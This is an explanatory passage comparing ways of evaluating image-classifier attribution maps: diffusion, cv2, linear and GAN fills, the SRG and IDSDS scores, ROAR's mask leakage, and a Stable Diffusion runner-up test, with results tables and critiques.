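Blücher and colleagues show that the ranking of three common attribution methods changes depending on whether masked regions are filled with content from a random training photograph or completed by a RePaint-type diffusion model. The methods are Integrated Gradients; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's score back through the network one layer at a time; and the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

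| Place | Random photograph, highest first | Random photograph, lowest first | Diffusion, highest first | Diffusion, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Plain gradient | Plain gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |

Integrated Gradients ranks first or last depending on the fill. In this example, changing the fill has the same effect as reversing the order of removal.

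Their full comparison covered 40 setups, combining five fills, four numbers of superpixels (from 25 to 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50. The other three fills were the dataset's average colour, colours sampled from the photograph, and cv2, a fast algorithm from 2004 that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole without training. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the setups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the highest-scored pixels were removed first, and 23 when the lowest-scored were removed first. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a method could choose the setup in which it does best.

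### Measuring how reliable the altered images are

Blücher and colleagues based their measure of reliability on their test with randomly hidden superpixels. It is the average probability of the original class:

R-OMS = average of p(c | x with a random fraction t replaced), for t from 0 to 1

The abbreviation stands for "reference out-of-model-scope". A high value means that the classifier can still use the visible parts of the photograph. This number is also a random map's score in the deletion test.

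Diffusion had the highest R-OMS for both versions of ResNet-50. Pieces of random photographs did badly because, although each piece is natural on its own, they don't match the rest of the picture. Diffusion and cv2 became more reliable as the superpixels got smaller, since small holes are easier to fill, while the three fills that don't use the surrounding pixels became more reliable as the superpixels got larger.

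Vision transformers allow another check because they process an image as a list of patches, some of which can be left out. When diffusion filled the masked patches, the network's probabilities and its internal values for the visible patches closely matched those produced with the masked patches left out. This is good evidence that diffusion fills have little effect of their own on the network, though a shortened list of patches may also differ from what the network was trained on.

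Like FID, R-OMS also rewards a fill that restores the hidden content, so a high score doesn't prove that the fill is reliable.

### Combining both orders of removal

The fill also limits how much better than random a map can score. When the highest-scored pixels are removed first, a perfect map can improve on a random map with area R by at most R, because the area can't fall below zero. When the lowest-scored pixels are removed first, the limit is 1 − R. If a fill quickly ruins recognition, R is small, so even a good map can score only slightly better than random in the deletion test. In the experiments, the differences between methods grew with R-OMS when the highest-scored pixels went first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank when the lowest-scored went first (−0.92).

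Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other to get the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = area with lowest-scored pixels first − area with highest-scored pixels first

A random map scores zero on average, whatever the fill. Some invented numbers for one map show how this helps:

| Fill | Random map | Highest first | Lowest first | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
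| Diffusion | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

In the deletion test alone, the map beats a random one by 0.08 with grey fill and by 0.30 with diffusion fill, but the SRG is the same for both fills. The SRG may also reduce the advantage of scattered maps, because the damage from scattered holes raises a map's score when the highest-scored pixels are removed first and lowers it when the lowest-scored are removed first.

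With SRG, the 40 setups produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in the placement of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's score across the setups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 when the gain over a random map was measured in each order separately.

Blücher and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy test needs a compute-intensive diffusion fill if it only removes pixels in order from highest-scored to lowest, but that cv2 is enough with SRG. Their final scores mostly support this. Both tests ranked LRP above the plain gradient, and the plain gradient above Integrated Gradients. But Shapley values scored well above LRP in the SRG test (0.40 to 0.47, depending on the fill used to compute them, against 0.35) and about the same as LRP in the diffusion test (0.20 to 0.22 against 0.21). So the SRG test with cv2 may not show how large the differences between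 methods are.

Maps also score better when the test uses the fill that made them. In the cv2 test, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with cv2 and 0.40 when computed with average colour. This advantage was too small to change the main result, since even Shapley values computed with a different fill from the test's beat every other method on SRG. Chang and colleagues' test of FIDO-CA has the same problem because it uses DeepFill, which also made the FIDO-CA maps.

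*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne) later applied the same subtraction to other quality measures, including localisation. It scored all 3,628,800 possible feature orders for a small tabular dataset with ten features. Comparing each order with its reverse preserved the original ranking for 85% of pairs, while a comparison with random orders needed more than six of them to do as well. SRG therefore provides a reference point that takes little computation, although a stable ranking can still be wrong.

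### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Another way to deal with off-distribution images is to retrain the classifier on them. In ROAR (remove and retrain), the experimenter removes the highest-scored pixels from every training image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map has found the important pixels, accuracy should drop.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in this. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and the experimenter uses a good map to cover the object in grey. The new classifier can still tell where the object was from which side is grey. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so the map gets the worst possible score even though it correctly identified the object.

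They describe the problem with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that B reveals about A. Here C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the filled image:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the new classifier can be. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information the pixel values give about the class when the mask is already known, and the test should measure this term. I(C; M) is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. I(C; M | x′) is the information about the class that the mask would add when the filled image is already known.

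In the left-or-right example, the pixel values contain no information about the class, and the mask provides 1 bit. With a grey fill, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With a fill that hides the hole perfectly, the last term is 1, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the classifier has to guess. A fill therefore prevents the leak if it makes the hole hard to detect.

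To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full photographs. When the fill was a constant colour, a separate network could identify the replaced pixels almost perfectly.

Their remedy is a fill that needs no training. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

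x = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) ÷ 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) ÷ 12

For example, if the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the computer solves their equations together, so colours spread across the hole. Adding a little random noise then makes the fill harder to detect.

With a constant colour, the rankings from the two orders of removal were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). The noisy linear fill raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.58. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. Testing one method without retraining took 33 seconds, while ROAR took 3,903.

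Rong and colleagues also trained a GAN to fill the holes. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after they removed the highest-scored half of the pixels, using maps from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients:

| Fill | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Noisy linear | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| GAN | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The gap between the columns shows how much a classifier gains from training on the altered images, either because it adapts to them or because it learns to infer the class from the masks. The gap is 60 points when the masked regions are filled with a constant colour and 4 when they are filled by the GAN. The regions filled by the GAN were also the hardest to detect.

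They still recommend the linear fill. The GAN took a lot of computation to train and tune, added patterns that weren't in the original, and failed when little of the photograph was left. After they removed the lowest-scored 90% of the pixels, the original classifier's accuracy was 33.0% with the GAN, 46.7% with a constant colour and 56.7% with the linear fill.

The linear fill worked less well on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes. It made the two orders agree more when the classifier was retrained but slightly less without retraining, which is the version they recommend. The fill may suit CIFAR-10 better because its photographs are tiny, so a missing pixel is rarely far from a visible one.

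### Repainting towards the runner-up class

The tests so far count any fall in the class probability as a success, including one that makes the classifier see a jigsaw puzzle. Cohen and colleagues count only a change to one specific class, the classifier's second choice for the original photograph. For each photograph, their test works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map for the predicted class and reduce it to patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
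2. Hide the highest-scored 10% of the patches.
3. Have Stable Diffusion fill them, with the name of the runner-up class as the prompt.
4. Run the classifier on the new picture. If its top class is not the runner-up, the score is 0.
5. If it is the runner-up, the score is a weight w between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for larger shares, up to 50% of the patches.

The weight checks whether the change in prediction came from the repainted area. To compute it, the experimenter makes two more maps with the method under test, both for the runner-up class:

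w = |T′ ∩ (T ∪ H)| ÷ |T′|

T is the set of highest-scored pixels in the original photograph, T′ is the corresponding set in the repainted picture, and H is the repainted area. If T′ contains 1,000 pixels, of which 600 lie in H and another 150 belong to T, the weight is 0.75. Without this weight, the methods' scores were closer together.

However, the weight doesn't penalise a method that marks the centre of every picture, whatever the class. Such a method gives the same T and T′, so its weight is always 1. It would still lose points whenever the prediction didn't change to the runner-up.

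Cohen and colleagues judged their test by how well it separated real maps from random ones. They rescaled each test's scores to a common range and measured the distance between the average real map and the random map. Higher is better:

| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
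| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Stable Diffusion did best on the three convolutional networks, though only slightly better than blur on ResNet-50. On the transformer, blur did marginally better than Stable Diffusion. The distance ignores the sign of the difference, so a test that ranked random maps above real ones could also score well.

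The random maps may also be too weak a baseline, because they produce scattered holes, which Stable Diffusion fills poorly. A random map may fail because the model can't draw the runner-up class in small separate patches, even if some of those patches contain important evidence. Random maps made of a few connected regions would be a fairer control. In work by Sobieski and colleagues, where the classifier guided the repainting, random connected shapes changed the prediction almost as often as regions chosen from an attribution map.

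The same doubt applies to SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of a photograph and often gives scattered maps. On the convolutional networks, it ranked first with all three heuristic fills, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, ranked higher with Stable Diffusion. Cohen and colleagues suspect that scattered holes push the image off-distribution and so inflate SmoothGrad's ranking. That is plausible, but their own test may underrate the method.

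They also ran a user study on cases where their test and a rival test scored different maps higher. Participants saw both maps and chose the one that better fitted the picture and the predicted class. The 22 participants gave 656 answers, which overwhelmingly favoured the map that scored higher on the inpainting test. Agreement between participants was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is complete agreement).

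Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that the preferred maps are both more convincing to people and more faithful to the classifier. The study supports only the first claim, because participants could not see which evidence the classifier used.

Stable Diffusion also limits the test to runner-up classes that it can generate, about two-thirds of the classes in ImageNet, and to masked regions that cover at most half the image. The test is slow on large datasets and evaluates only the attribution map for the top prediction.

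### Replacing tumours with normal tissue

Afshar and colleagues built a similar test for microscope images of lymph nodes, called inpainting-based occlusion (IBO). They trained a diffusion model only on normal tissue and used RePaint to fill the masked regions, so masking a tumour should replace it with healthy tissue. The classifier, a ResNet-50, distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 98.6% accuracy.

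One study tested seven methods from the Grad-CAM family on 100 tumour images of 512 × 512 pixels. For each map, the researchers grouped the pixels into five levels of importance and inpainted the top four levels one after another, keeping the earlier inpainting. They then measured the area under the curve of the tumour probability, where a smaller area means a better map.

The inpainted images were closer to the originals than images with any other fill. With all four levels replaced, the LPIPS distance was 0.218 for IBO, 0.390 for blur, 0.452 for average colour, 0.454 for Rong and colleagues' noisy linear fill and 0.557 for black. The linear fill was no better than average colour on these larger images. However, an inpainter can also get a lower LPIPS distance by redrawing the tumour.

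To check the rankings, Afshar and colleagues ranked the methods by how much their maps overlapped the tumour outlines in the dataset, and treated that order as correct. IBO put five of the seven methods in the right place (71%), compared with three for the best of the other fills (reported as 42%). IBO's rankings were 0.29 places off on average, compared with 0.86 for the next best fills.

The overlaps themselves make these figures much less impressive. FullGrad was clearly the best at 0.690 and Eigen-CAM clearly the worst at 0.426, and every fill ranked those two correctly. The other five methods had overlaps between 0.644 and 0.648, so with 100 images their "correct" order is probably due to chance. Ordering these five at random would match or beat IBO's result about 9% of the time.

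Like labelled boxes, the outlines may not match the evidence the classifier uses. The study therefore gives good reason to think IBO's images are more natural, but little reason to think its rankings are more accurate.

### Training the classifier on deleted patches

An experimenter can also train the classifier to handle an unnatural fill, instead of making the fill look natural. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) train an ImageNet classifier for another 30 passes through the data, with one randomly chosen patch replaced by the average colour in half of the training images. Photographs with a blank patch then fall within the distribution the classifier was trained on.

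ROAR requires training a new classifier for every attribution method, whereas this approach uses one classifier for all. It also avoids the leak of class information through the mask that Rong and colleagues found. The blank patch is placed at random, so the mutual information between class and mask, I(C; M), is zero.

To test a map, Hesse and colleagues divide the photograph into patches and blank them out one at a time. Their score is the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS):

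IDSDS = average over images of r(a, d)

Here a lists the sum of the map's values in each patch, d lists how far the class's raw score falls when that patch is blank, and r is the Spearman correlation between the two lists. Suppose a map gives four patches sums of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the score falls by 2.0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The map has the second and third patches in the wrong order, so r is 0.8. Because only the order matters, r can also be compared between different classifiers.

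The extra training takes about 7 hours for a ResNet-50 and hardly changes its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which went from 76.1% to 76.9%. When the most damaging patch was blank, the training raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 57.9% to 64.6% for ViT-B/16.

These gains show that part of the original fall occurred because the classifier had not been trained on blank patches. But the classifier may also have learned to rely on evidence elsewhere in the picture. Hesse and colleagues argue that the training barely harms the classifier's accuracy or its learned features. Still, two equally accurate classifiers can use different evidence, so a map that is faithful to the retrained classifier may be less faithful to the original. Inpainting avoids this problem because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

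Training on blank patches doesn't remove the ambiguity about predictable evidence either. A classifier often trained on photographs with a missing patch learns to predict the class from the remaining pixels, which is close to what the conditional average describes, so the zebra's flank would probably still get a low score.

The test also blanks out only one patch at a time, so it can't detect evidence that appears twice in a picture. It doesn't measure the order of pixels within a patch, though the rankings were similar with 16 and 64 patches.

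SmoothGrad shows how much the choice of test still matters:

| Test | Images | Fill | Effect of averaging over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Constant colour | Worst of four versions of Integrated Gradients with the highest-scored pixels removed first, best with the lowest first |
| Rong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Noisy linear | Best of the four in both orders |
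| Blücher and colleagues | ImageNet | cv2, both orders combined | Raised the plain gradient from 0.25 to 0.30, lowered Integrated Gradients from 0.23 to 0.12 |
| Hesse and colleagues | ImageNet | Average colour, after training on blank patches | Made every method they tried it on worse |

The tests differ in their images, hole shapes and fills, so any of these could have caused the disagreement. Hesse and colleagues' result still gives some support to Cohen and colleagues' suspicion about SmoothGrad. Hesse and colleagues use the same square holes for every map, so a scattered map's score can't rise because scattered holes disrupt the classifier, or fall because Stable Diffusion fills such holes badly.
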